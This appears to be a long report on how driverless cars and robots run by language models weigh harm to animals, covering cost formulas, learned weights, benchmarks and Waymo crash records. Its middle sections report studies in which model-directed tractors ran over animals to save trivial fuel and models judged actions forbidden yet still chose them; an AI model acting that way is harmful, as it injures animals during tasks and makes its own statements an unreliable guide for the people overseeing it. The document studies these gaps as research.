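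Animals therefore need a separate term. The cost of a manoeuvre is:

cost = expected human harm + (animal weight × expected animal harm) + property damage + delay

Every term has to be in the same unit. If the unit is one human death, an injury counts as a fraction of a death, and a planner can convert money by dividing it by the value of a statistical life, which is $11.6 million in the United States. Expected animal harm is the probability that the animal dies, plus an allowance for injury. Each kind of animal has its own weight and term.

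Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, one of the researchers behind rulebooks, objects to combining everything into one score, arguing in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that such a score hides the trade-offs and that "if safety truly comes first, you can't capture that with a single weight". In the formula above, enough delay or enough dead pigeons could indeed outweigh harm to a person. But no car that drives on public roads puts safety first in this absolute sense. As Goodall pointed out, a car programmed to follow a rule against harming people literally might never shift into gear, because entering traffic always carries some risk.

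Engineers can also combine the two methods. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be merged into a weighted sum, so a rulebook could rank a limit on human risk first and use the cost formula for everything below it. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner similarly combines a maximum acceptable risk with weights. The limit would stop a large flock of pigeons from outweighing a person, and the weights would let the car brake for a dog when the danger to people is slight.

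### The break-even weight

The formula can also show how much an animal has to matter before the car should protect it. Leaving out property and delay for the moment, braking is better than carrying on if the animal weight multiplied by the animal harm avoided is greater than the added human risk. The two options are equally good at the break-even weight:

break-even weight = added human risk ÷ animal harm avoided

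Suppose, with invented figures, that the dog on the town street has a 0.8 chance of dying if the car carries on. Hard braking cuts that chance by 0.7, to 0.1, but adds 9 in a million to the risk that a person dies. The break-even weight of a dog's death relative to a human death is therefore 0.000009 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.000013. At these odds, braking saves about 78,000 dogs for each human death it causes. Anyone who gives the dog's death more than the break-even weight should want the car to brake.

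Suppose swerving would also cut the dog's risk by 0.7, but would add 1 in 1,000 to the human risk. The break-even weight for swerving is then about 0.0014, more than 100 times the weight for braking. A car that can brake should never swerve here, whatever weight it gives the dog, because braking protects the dog equally well and is safer for people. The break-even weight for swerving matters only when braking would come too late.

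The table compares the choices under different rules. The money ratio is the $10,000 from the survey of dog owners divided by $11.6 million. The welfare-based weights come from welfare ranges for dogs, and the low one is reduced for lower moral status and for goods other than pleasant experience. Below a ceiling, the car does whatever is best for the dog.

| Rule | If the car can brake in time | If it can only swerve |
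|---|---|---|
| Strict human priority | Carries on | Carries on |
| Ceiling of 1 in a million added human risk | Carries on | Carries on |
| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 added human risk | Brakes | Carries on |
| Low welfare-based weight, 0.00003 | Brakes | Carries on |
| Money ratio, 0.00086 | Brakes | Carries on |
| Middle welfare-based weight, 0.1 | Brakes | Swerves |

Braking is the better choice under all three weights, although the highest is more than 3,000 times the lowest. People who disagree about what a dog's life is worth could therefore agree on this rule. They would disagree about swerving, which is the better choice under the middle welfare-based weight even though it gives a person a one in a thousand risk of death. Most people would probably reject swerving at that risk, which is a good reason to combine a high weight with a ceiling.

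No car can distinguish a human risk of 9 in a million from one of 20 in a million, but the choice to brake doesn't depend on that precision. With the money ratio, braking remains the better choice unless the true risk is at least 67 times the estimate. If the van were so close that braking added a human risk of 9 in 10,000, the break-even weight would rise to about 0.0013. The money ratio would then favour carrying on, but the middle welfare-based weight would still favour braking.

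Vehicle damage can add more to the expected cost of braking than the danger to people does. Suppose braking also creates a 5% chance of a bump that costs $5,000 to repair. The expected repair cost is $250. Dividing this by the value of a statistical life gives an equivalent risk of a human death of about 22 in a million, more than twice the risk that braking adds. Including the repair cost raises the break-even weight to about 0.000044, so the low welfare-based weight no longer favours braking. A ten-second delay for a passenger whose time is worth $20 an hour adds less than six cents, which makes no practical difference.

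A risk that seems negligible for one car can be serious for a fleet. If a company's cars braked like this 100,000 times a year, they would save about 70,000 dogs and cause about 0.9 human deaths. The money ratio easily justifies that, but a company might be horrified to find it had planned for nearly one human death a year. It could program its cars to brake hard only when the van is further back, or to slow down earlier so that they rarely have to choose.

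### What a specification has to state

A usable specification has to state which animals each weight covers, and the sensors must be able to tell those groups apart. An instruction to "give due regard to animals" is too vague to program. "Mammals between 5 and 40 kilograms" might work, but "pets" would not, because a stray dog looks the same as a lost pet. Bendel's special treatment of rare species has a similar problem, since a car can hardly distinguish a rare toad from a common one in the dark. A map of the places where rare toads cross would be more reliable. Animals that fit no group need a default weight, or the software will probably treat them as debris. A horse with a rider or a guide dog with its handler should come under the rules for people.

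The specification also has to cover doubtful classification. The simplest method, using the most likely label, can be dangerous. Suppose the software gives an object a 60% chance of being a dog, a 30% chance of being a bag and a 10% chance of being a child. With weights of 0.001 for a dog, zero for a bag and 1 for a child, the object's expected weight is 0.1006, nearly all of it from the child. The car should therefore brake almost as hard as it would for a person. This also protects many dogs, because the car will often have to stop when the software can't rule out a child. As classification improves, dogs lose this accidental protection and depend more on their assigned weight.

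The number of animals also matters. If a duck has a weight of 0.0003, one duck would not justify the swerve in the example, but ten ducks, with a combined weight of 0.003, would. The specification could add up the weights, count only the animal that stands to lose most, or add up the weights within a limit. Adding them up with a ceiling on human risk seems the best compromise, because more animals would then justify more delay and damage to the car but never a serious danger to a person.

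If a planner weighted only deaths, the car would ignore injuries. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) divides human injuries into five levels and assigns penalties with a factorial-squared function. Squaring the factorials of one to five gives penalties of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. This steep rise makes the car prioritize avoiding severe collisions.

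That scale would be misleading for a dog. If death is the fifth level, a collision that leaves the dog with a fourth-level injury counts only 4% as much as killing it. The planner would therefore treat late braking that wounds the dog as a near-complete success. But a dog that survives with a broken pelvis may suffer for days and then die, which Singer and Tse consider worse than a quick death. A better scale would use veterinary records to estimate how often animals survive an impact at each speed, and count the expected hours of suffering as well as the lost years of life.

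Property can enter the formula as damage to cars, fences and parked vans, or as the animal itself, which legally belongs to somebody. The specification has to keep the two separate. If the dog's weight already comes from what owners would pay to keep a dog alive, adding the dog's market value as property would count the same loss twice. The rank of property matters too. Konstantin Slutsky, another of the rulebook researchers, told Iowa State University that a law could make avoiding harm to "humans or property" the top priority and leave manufacturers to rank their other goals below it. He meant this only as an illustration, but under such a law a car could not scrape a parked van to save a dog, even though Germany's Ethics Commission thought a car should do so.

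This example shows why it matters who sets the values. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, made after public debate, should set the priorities for safety and liability, rather than engineers. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave their weights open and call for a social consensus among all road users. Neither group discusses who would speak for animals in that debate. A transport ministry would hear from carmakers, insurers and cyclists, but it would have to seek out vets and ecologists.

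A regulator could reasonably set the ceiling on human risk and a minimum weight for each group of animals, and let manufacturers choose higher weights. The regulator should also require manufacturers to publish the weights they use. Otherwise, outsiders would have to estimate them from the cars' behaviour.

### Settings that owners can change

A manufacturer could let owners choose the values instead of choosing one set for everybody. Geisslinger and colleagues think that countries, cultures and even individuals may want different weights, and they call user choice an important requirement. They cite a proposal by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how far the car favours their own safety over other people's. Passengers could use a similar control to set how much delay or risk they would accept to spare an animal.

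The case for owner settings is strongest inside the home. LADYBIRD's buyers could have it modified to suit their views, for instance to spare ladybirds but suck up spiders. Bendel argues that moral machines do not need a worldwide agreement on ethics, because the owner's morality is what counts in a house or garden. The robot does what its owner would have done anyway, and people who care about insects can buy a kinder machine, just as they buy fair-trade coffee.

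This argument is fairly good for spiders in a living room, since an owner who dislikes them could use an ordinary vacuum cleaner. It is weaker for the garden, which Bendel also includes, because a hedgehog may visit a dozen gardens in a night and belongs to none of their owners. Injuring one can also be an offence, so an owner's preference doesn't settle the matter.

Much of the danger on the road falls on other people. A dog lover who turned up the animal weight would make the car brake harder, even with a van behind it whose driver had not agreed to the extra risk. Someone in a hurry could set the weight to zero, putting dogs on the route at greater risk. Delivery companies would have a strong reason to do the same, because each could cut its costs a little and blame competition for the harm.

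Settings would also make cars harder to predict and test. A car with five levels of protection for each of four groups of animals would have 625 combinations, and a safety authority could test only a few. A driver following a taxi would not know whether it was likely to stop for a squirrel. After a crash, the manufacturer and the owner could dispute who was at fault, since the owner chose the setting but the manufacturer offered it.

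Supporters of settings can point out that a fixed weight also imposes a contested view on everyone who uses the car, and that choice may make people more willing to accept driverless cars. These reasons support letting people give up their own time more than letting them decide how much danger to impose on others. A passenger could choose a slower route that avoids a toad crossing, or a lower speed on forest roads at dusk, and the mower's owner could keep it in its shed for extra hours. None of these choices requires a van driver to take a greater risk, and a regulator could stop owners from lowering the animal weights below the minimum.

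## Weightings learned from data: end-to-end driving and robots run by language models

A manufacturer can publish its animal weights only if it knows what they are. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, with no cost function that an engineer could inspect and edit. Such a car still brakes for some animals and not for others, so it has learned implicit weights during training.

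### Copying human drivers

A neural network is a long chain of calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In imitation learning, developers show the network recordings of people driving. At each moment in a recording, the network predicts what the driver did next, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The trained network treats animals roughly as the recorded drivers did.

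Copying goes wrong when drivers react differently to the same situation. Suppose 30% of drivers braked hard for a dog, at 7 metres per second squared, and the rest didn't brake. A network trained to minimise its squared error would learn the average, 2.1 metres per second squared, which no driver chose. On the town street, with the dog 25 metres ahead, a car braking that gently from 50 km/h would still hit it at about 39 km/h. Developers can avoid this by having the network predict several manoeuvres and a probability for each. But a car that always picks the most likely manoeuvre would never brake for the dog, because most drivers didn't.

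Recordings also leave out the drivers' reasons. A driver who never noticed a hedgehog and one who noticed it and didn't care produce the same recording, so the network learns to ignore hedgehogs even if most drivers would have braked if they had seen them. Drivers brake for moose largely to protect themselves, and the network copies that braking too.

Animals in the road are rare in ordinary driving. If they appear in one clip out of 10,000, a network that ignored them would score almost as well on average. Developers therefore pick out rare clips and show them to the network more often. Showing a clip ten times as often has about the same effect as counting each mistake in it ten times as heavily, so the people who balance the training data help set the weight given to animals, probably without thinking of it that way.

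### What the reward penalises

In reinforcement learning, the network tries manoeuvres, usually in simulation, and receives a score called a reward for each result. Training makes high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. Suppose hitting a dog subtracts 10 points and braking hard subtracts 1. Braking then gives a higher average score only if it cuts the chance of hitting the dog by more than 10 percentage points. The developer chose both penalties but may never have worked out the threshold they create.

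A reward can give animals weights that nobody would choose on purpose, even if it never mentions animals. Suppose it penalises each collision in proportion to the change in the car's speed, as a simple measure of severity. For a 1,500-kilogram car, hitting a 4-kilogram cat would then count about 6% as much as hitting a 70-kilogram person, and hitting a 500-kilogram moose would count more than five times as much as hitting the person.

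Developers can also train a system to follow an explicit ranking. *MoralityGym* (2026), a test for software agents that make a series of decisions, includes a ranking in which the agent should first minimise the number of humans harmed, then the number of animals, then the number of robots. An agent trained to score well on that ranking would learn something close to strict human priority.

Human reviewers also influence what the network learns when they grade clips of a car's driving. A reviewer who marks a stop for a pigeon as needless braking teaches the network to ignore pigeons. A reviewer who can't see a kitten in dark footage may mark a correct stop as a mistake.

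Tesla used training to change how its cars treat small animals in an April 2026 release of its Full Self-Driving software (Tesla Oracle, *Tesla FSD v14.3*, 2026). According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5*, Tesla concentrated reinforcement learning on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety". The notes don't give the size of those rewards, so outsiders cannot tell how much delay or extra braking Tesla now accepts to spare a cat.

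The same release made the software react 20% faster. If it previously took half a second to react, the car now starts braking more than a metre earlier at 50 km/h, which helps every animal it detects. Faster reactions and larger rewards do little for an animal that the cameras barely register, such as a grey kitten on dark tarmac.

### Why a learned weight is hard to read or change

An engineer can double the animal weight in a cost function by editing one number. In a neural network, the response to a dog depends on a vast number of parameters that also affect the response to children, shadows and plastic bags. The network may not even give dogs the same weight in every situation. Because of chance patterns in its training data, it could brake for a brown dog at noon but not at dusk, or on a wide road but not on a narrow one.

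Tesla has used this difference to argue for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the car's path as the product of "continuous probabilistic optimization", which the company considers incompatible with traditional rule-based regulation. That may be a fair objection to rules about how the software must calculate, but it is a poor one to rules about results, since a regulator can require a car to stop for a dummy dog without knowing how the network works.

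Changing a learned weight usually means more training, which can alter other behaviour, and later training can undo the change. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on ANIMA, their 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on compassionate questions and answers scored 40%. After 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals, the advantage had disappeared.

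The comparison between the two methods is uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much text on compassion as the answers did. The fading matters more for this section than the comparison does. A driving network is a different kind of model, but a company that retrains one to brake more smoothly should check whether it still brakes for dogs.

### Robots that take instructions in words

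Language models now direct robots. A person gives an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen", the model breaks it into steps, and simpler software carries out each movement. A vision-language model takes camera images as well as text, so it can take into account what is in the room when it plans. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a model for controlling robots, in July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026).

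General-purpose models have become very good at planning robot tasks. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models written descriptions of tasks and used a program to check each plan. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. For example, a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby might leave it on a table instead of in a drawer. Among 18 openly available models, planning success rose steeply with model size, ranging from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%.

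In this test, a model has to infer the dangers from facts in the task description. A model that overlooks a child near a knife could easily overlook a cat asleep in a washing machine.

Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) argued in *Speciesist bias in AI* that language models absorb habits from the text they learn from, including the habit of denying that animals have minds. A cleaning robot run by such a model might treat a spider as dirt because people write about spiders that way, even if its manufacturer never considered how it should treat spiders.

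### What language models answer about animals

Researchers first tested such opinions with the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) found that the models of the time generally put people before pets, as the website's human visitors did, but often applied this preference more rigidly. A larger follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas and measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human averages. Making a model ten times larger reduced the distance by about 21%.

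That distance combines the preference for humans over pets with eight others, such as those for younger people and for higher-status people. A model can therefore move closer to human opinion overall without changing how it treats a dog. Some of the human preferences were prejudices, so moving closer is not always an improvement.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models about 1,003 statements that expressed speciesist attitudes, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Newer or more capable models were not consistently more critical.

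The team also gave seven models the sinking-boat dilemmas that Wilks and Caviola had put to children and adults. The models nearly always saved one person rather than 100 dogs or pigs, whereas 61% of adults saved the person rather than 100 dogs. If a robot acted on the models' answers, its implied weight for a dog's death would be below 0.01.

Other answers would worry people who put humans first. When the researchers described a human and a chimpanzee as having equal mental capacities, the answers from all seven models showed no preference between them. When the chimpanzee was described as more capable, the answers from five of the seven favoured saving it. Human respondents preferred the human in every case. The argument from marginal cases applies to these answers too, since a care robot that ranked a severely disabled patient below a clever animal would be alarming, however well it treated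 animals.

AnimalHarmBench (2025) tests how much harm a model's written answers might do to animals. It uses both Reddit questions and synthetic ones, and another language model grades the answers. This is useful for evaluating a chatbot that advises farmers or pet owners, but it doesn't cover the harm a robot can do through its physical actions.

### Rules written for robots

A developer can give a language model written rules, often called a constitution. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used one at Google DeepMind to run 53 robots in four buildings over seven months. A vision-language model described what each robot's camera recorded, a language model proposed tasks, and a second check rejected tasks that broke the rules.

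The first rule forbids injuring a human being and does not mention animals. A later safety rule says that the robot "shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things". This should stop a robot from trying to pick up a cat, but it does not cover a cat lying between the robot and the sponge it has chosen to pick up, because picking up the sponge is not a task involving an animal.

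Even the wording about tasks is loose, since one of the examples that teaches the model to apply the rules accepts watering a plant, which is a living thing. The robots also had protections that did not depend on interpretation. They stopped when the force on their joints passed a limit, which may protect a cat's tail better than any rule in the constitution. A person also normally kept them in sight.

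Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI write the rules instead. Their software added dangers to ordinary photographs of homes and offices, then produced rules to prevent the resulting accidents. The first rule of one generated constitution gives priority to "the safety and well-being of humans and other living beings", which, read literally, includes plants. The second rule forbids causing harm or distress, but only to humans. Neither rule specifies how much danger to a person a robot may accept to spare a cat.

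In 84.3% of cases, a model given the best generated constitution agreed with human judgements about what a robot should do. But the test, ASIMOV, took its injury questions from American hospital records, so they concern injured people. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that the test's second version also draws on real human injuries. A model could do well on such questions without having to protect an animal.

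Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a long, unranked list of things to weigh, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. That rules out a weight of zero for any animal that the model classifies as such a being, but a robot's manufacturer must still decide, for example, how long a mower should wait for a hedgehog.

### A tractor, a pig and two units of fuel

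*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written instructions affect what a model does when sparing an animal uses extra fuel. Nine language models each directed a crew of two tractors in a text-based farm game. When an animal blocked the route, the game paused and the model chose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, and steering around it, which usually used two units. After the first load, fetching more corn took about 12 units of fuel from a neighbour's field or 40 from the crew's own.

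One version of the instructions told the model that its morality would count towards its score and that it should behave as a moral agent would. The other version left this out, and neither mentioned animals. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animal.

| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
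| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With the moral instruction, the ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran over 17.8% of animals. Hitting a rock would have damaged the tractor, and all nine models steered around almost every one, so they were evidently able to use the controls. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn while killing three animals in 712 encounters, so sparing animals did not require a poor harvest.

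Operating details easily weakened the moral instruction. The instructions also contained four points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. Removing those points lowered Sonnet 5's rate to about 3% and Gemini's to about 4%. Replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length lowered Gemini's rate about as much, so their content mattered. A real robot's instructions would consist largely of such details.

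Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. The researchers suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. If so, a robot run by one of these models might spare a neighbour's dog and run over a fox.

When the fuel needed to steer around an animal rose from one unit to eight, the rate at which Sonnet 5 drove over animals rose from 17% to about 39%. Even eight units is less fuel than it takes to fetch one load, and no tractor ran out, so the test cannot show whether a model would give up a load of corn to spare a pig. It does show that many models would not give up a trivial amount of fuel unless told to be moral. The rules also said that flattening anything except a rock carried no penalty, which some models may have taken as permission.

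### From written answers to physical behaviour

A model's statements about animals are a weak guide to its actions, even before a robot is involved. In Jotautaitė and colleagues' writing tests, models refused 95% of requests to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but usually complied with similar requests about farm animals. On the virtual farm, farm animals fared better than non-farmed ones. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the non-farmed animals were different and few people feel about opossums as they do about dolphins, but nobody could have predicted the tractor results from the writing tests.

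Two tests of how models act can also rank them differently. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the others between 19% and 40%. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the customer's request, so some of the harmful bookings reflect ordinary obedience. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst on the tractor test.

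The models avoided a Hawaiian dolphin swim 83% of the time but a Moroccan camel ride only 2% of the time. Across the 13 kinds of outing, they more often avoided those where more of the public discussion concerned animal welfare. The pattern is tentative because there were so few kinds of outing, but it suggests that a robot could learn to protect the animals people campaign about and neglect the rest.

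*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the gap between what models say and what they do. It studied three models that sometimes judged an action forbidden and still preferred it. Altering the internal signals behind the judgement had only 1 to 4% as much effect on the preferred action as altering the signals tied directly to action. Teaching a model to condemn running over hedgehogs might therefore do little to stop it from running them over, though the experiment involved software tools, not robots. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples closer to physical movement, in which a model navigating a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into it.

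*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that models' explanations of their choices help predict their other choices, including in Moral Machine dilemmas. But those choices are also written answers. None of these experiments put a robot near a live animal, so the evidence on physical behaviour is indirect.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second ASIMOV test, which includes limits specific to a robot's body, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC*, every leading model of the time broke at least 30% of those limits. Jindal and colleagues improved the results by training models to reason before answering.

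Reasoning also made a large difference on the virtual farm. With the moral instruction in place, turning reasoning off raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of driving over animals from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. A language model can't write out its reasoning in the half second a car may have to respond to a dog. Language models are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as which road to take at dusk or whether to mow tonight. Faster software with an explicit braking rule can handle the last seconds before a possible collision.

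## Testing and auditing how a machine treats animals

A company that trains its cars on data may not know how much weight the cars give an animal. Outsiders know even less and have to infer it from crashes and tests. The death of KitKat, a San Francisco shop cat, left more public records than most animal strikes, so it is a good case for checking how much outsiders can learn from such records.

### Three accounts of KitKat's death

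A driverless Waymo ran over a cat named KitKat outside his home, Randa's Market, at about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025. Three days later the company told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told the site that KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking under it.

In November Waymo sent a fuller account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the cat sat partly under the front right corner of the parked car while passengers were boarding. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further underneath. The pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement, the car left, and its right rear tyre hit the cat.

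Footage from the shop's security cameras, published in December, supports the account Waymo gave the regulator and contradicts the one it gave the press. By Mission Local's timing, KitKat was under the vehicle for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel blamed. That is a decent reason for leaving her out, but it doesn't explain why the company got the timing wrong.

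No software could have saved a cat that ran under a moving car at the last moment. If the cat had already been there for 25 seconds, the car only had to wait, which would have delayed the passengers slightly and endangered almost nobody. A human driver might have missed the cat too, since the road beside the front wheel is hard to see from the driver's seat, but the woman could have knocked on the window.

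### What an auditor would still need

The crash report describes the cat's movements but not how the software interpreted them. Someone at Waymo could have written the description from recordings afterwards, so it doesn't prove that the car detected the cat at the time. An auditor would have to check what the system did at every step, from sensing the cat to acting, because failures at different steps need different remedies.

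| Question | Record needed | Remedy if this step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors register the cat? | Raw camera, lidar and radar data | Sensors that cover the ground beside the bumper |
| Did the software recognise it? | Object classes and confidence scores | More training images of cats close to the car |
| When did the software stop tracking it? | Tracking log | Assume the cat is still there until it comes out |
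| How did the software interpret the woman? | Her predicted path, and any label for crouching or reaching | Wait when someone reaches under the car |
| Did the planner consider waiting? | The options it compared and their scores | A different rule or a higher animal weight |
| Did the car register the impact? | Wheel and motion-sensor data | Better detection of small impacts |

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence" and immediately forget anything that goes underneath them. That would explain what happened, but Cummings was judging from outside the company. The public records are equally consistent with software that never detected the cat.

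Waymo has sometimes disclosed what its cars detected before a collision. In *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, Guzman (2023) quotes the company's statement that its system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company wrote that its system detected the child and slowed the car, according to The Washington Times (2026). A company that can choose when to release these details has a reason to release the flattering ones, so an auditor needs the logs for every strike.

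Regulators can demand information about how automated vehicles behave. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into the Santa Monica crash within a week, and the NTSB, a separate federal agency, published early findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Regulators don't always wait for an injury. NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses after a media report of one incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

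These powers exist to protect people, but KitKat's death could justify using them, because a car that loses track of a cat under its bumper might also lose track of a toddler or someone who has fallen.

### When a company has to report hitting an animal

Waymo reported KitKat's death under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The definition does not mention animals.

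A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow or involves a "vulnerable road user", a term that covers only people. It must report a less serious crash by the middle of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, it must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object. Even an unverified news story or neighbour's complaint triggers these duties.

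Waymo has reported strikes on cats and dogs under the property-damage rule, which fits their legal status as property. Wild animals generally belong to nobody, so a company seems to have no duty to report hitting one unless the collision also damages something or hurts a person. Collisions that harm only a wild animal therefore probably never appear in the data. Waymo cited the towing of the car as its reason for reporting collisions with a deer in California, *Report 30270-15249* (2026), and a raccoon in Texas, *Report 30270-13663* (2026).

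Before June 2025, companies had to report a crash that caused any injury or property damage, as the law firm Buchalter (2023) explains. The change makes little difference when a car hits a pet, because the car is usually the only vehicle involved. It matters more when a car brakes for a pet and another vehicle bumps it from behind. If that does less than $1,000 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The data therefore omit some crashes that happen because a car braked for an animal.

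More serious crashes of that kind are in the data but easy to miss. In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo slowed and began changing lanes for a dog, and a car hit it from behind. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries. *Report 30270-13372* (2025) lists this as a crash with a passenger car, so a search for crashes with animals would not find it.

The data also miss some animal deaths. Waymo reported in *Report 30270-13270* (2025) that a domestic animal it hit in San Francisco that November had "sustained injuries". The animal, a dog, had severe pelvic injuries and its family later had it put down, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article. The order requires updates only for crashes serious enough for a five-day report, so Waymo did not have to add the death.

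Companies may also claim that their description of a crash is confidential. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla is the only company that withholds the details of all its crashes this way. Without the description, the public can learn that a car hit an animal, but not which kind of animal or whether the car braked.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require total mileage, near misses or independent checks of the reports under its crash-reporting order, largely because of the burden on companies. It sees the order as a way to spot defects early, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and animal-welfare groups could use the comment period to ask that the form also record the animal's species, whether the car detected it and when the car began to brake.

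### What the counts and reports reveal

Waymo's cars were in at least 14 collisions with animals between mid-2021 and December 2025, five of them fatal. Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* attributes this count to the San Francisco Chronicle, which took it from NHTSA's data. A later article that Ghanamma reposted counts at least nine collisions from July 2025 to July 2026, and Waymo described the animal as domestic in six of them. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures would count some animals twice.

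The individual reports are more useful than the totals. In several of them, the animal came out from among parked cars at night. In August 2024 a small dog ran out in San Francisco, and the car braked heavily but hit it with a front tyre while coming to a stop (*Report 30270-8632*, 2024). In June 2026 another dog in the city kept crossing as the car slowed and steered away, and the two collided (*Report 30270-15403*, 2026). Two strikes in Austin in September 2025 also happened on narrow streets with cars parked on both sides (*Report 30270-11698*, 2025; *Report 30270-11840*, 2025).

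The two San Francisco cars were already trying to avoid the dogs, so giving harm to animals more weight might not have saved either dog. Driving more slowly past parked cars at night probably would have helped. The report on the dog that died after the November 2025 collision is less informative because Waymo didn't say whether the car detected the dog or braked.

### Musk's charge against Waymo

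In October 2026, Elon Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" that "run over a lot of pets" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). He also claimed that Tesla had solved the problem of detecting grey kittens on grey tarmac, but gave no data.

Published figures put the rate of reported animal collisions for Tesla's robotaxis at about 24 times that of Waymo's cars. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles (about 275 million kilometres) without a human driver and had 14 reported collisions with animals, or about one every 20 million kilometres. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin drove roughly 500,000 miles (800,000 kilometres) between July and November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tesla reported one collision with an animal, according to Ghanamma.

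That comparison is too weak to condemn Tesla. One collision in 800,000 kilometres is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 140,000 kilometres to one per 30 million, a range that includes Waymo's. The Tesla also had a human supervisor, and supervisors may have prevented other strikes. The two fleets drove in different cities and at different hours.

Waymo's supporters can't use the figures to defend the company either, because nobody systematically records how many pets human drivers hit. Suppose human drivers hit a cat or dog once every 400,000 kilometres. Over the distance Waymo's cars had driven, human drivers would have hit nearly 700, about 50 times as many as Waymo reported. But if Waymo learns of only one strike in 50, its cars hit pets about as often as human drivers do.

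Waymo's good safety record with people doesn't show how its cars treat animals. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of them per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's own comparison finds 82% fewer crashes that injure people. Neither comparison covers most harm to animals, because a driver who hits a cat often tells nobody.

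A rising count could also reflect more driving. Waymo's total was just under 100 million miles in mid-2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). Its cars therefore drove more than 40% of their total distance in the following six months.

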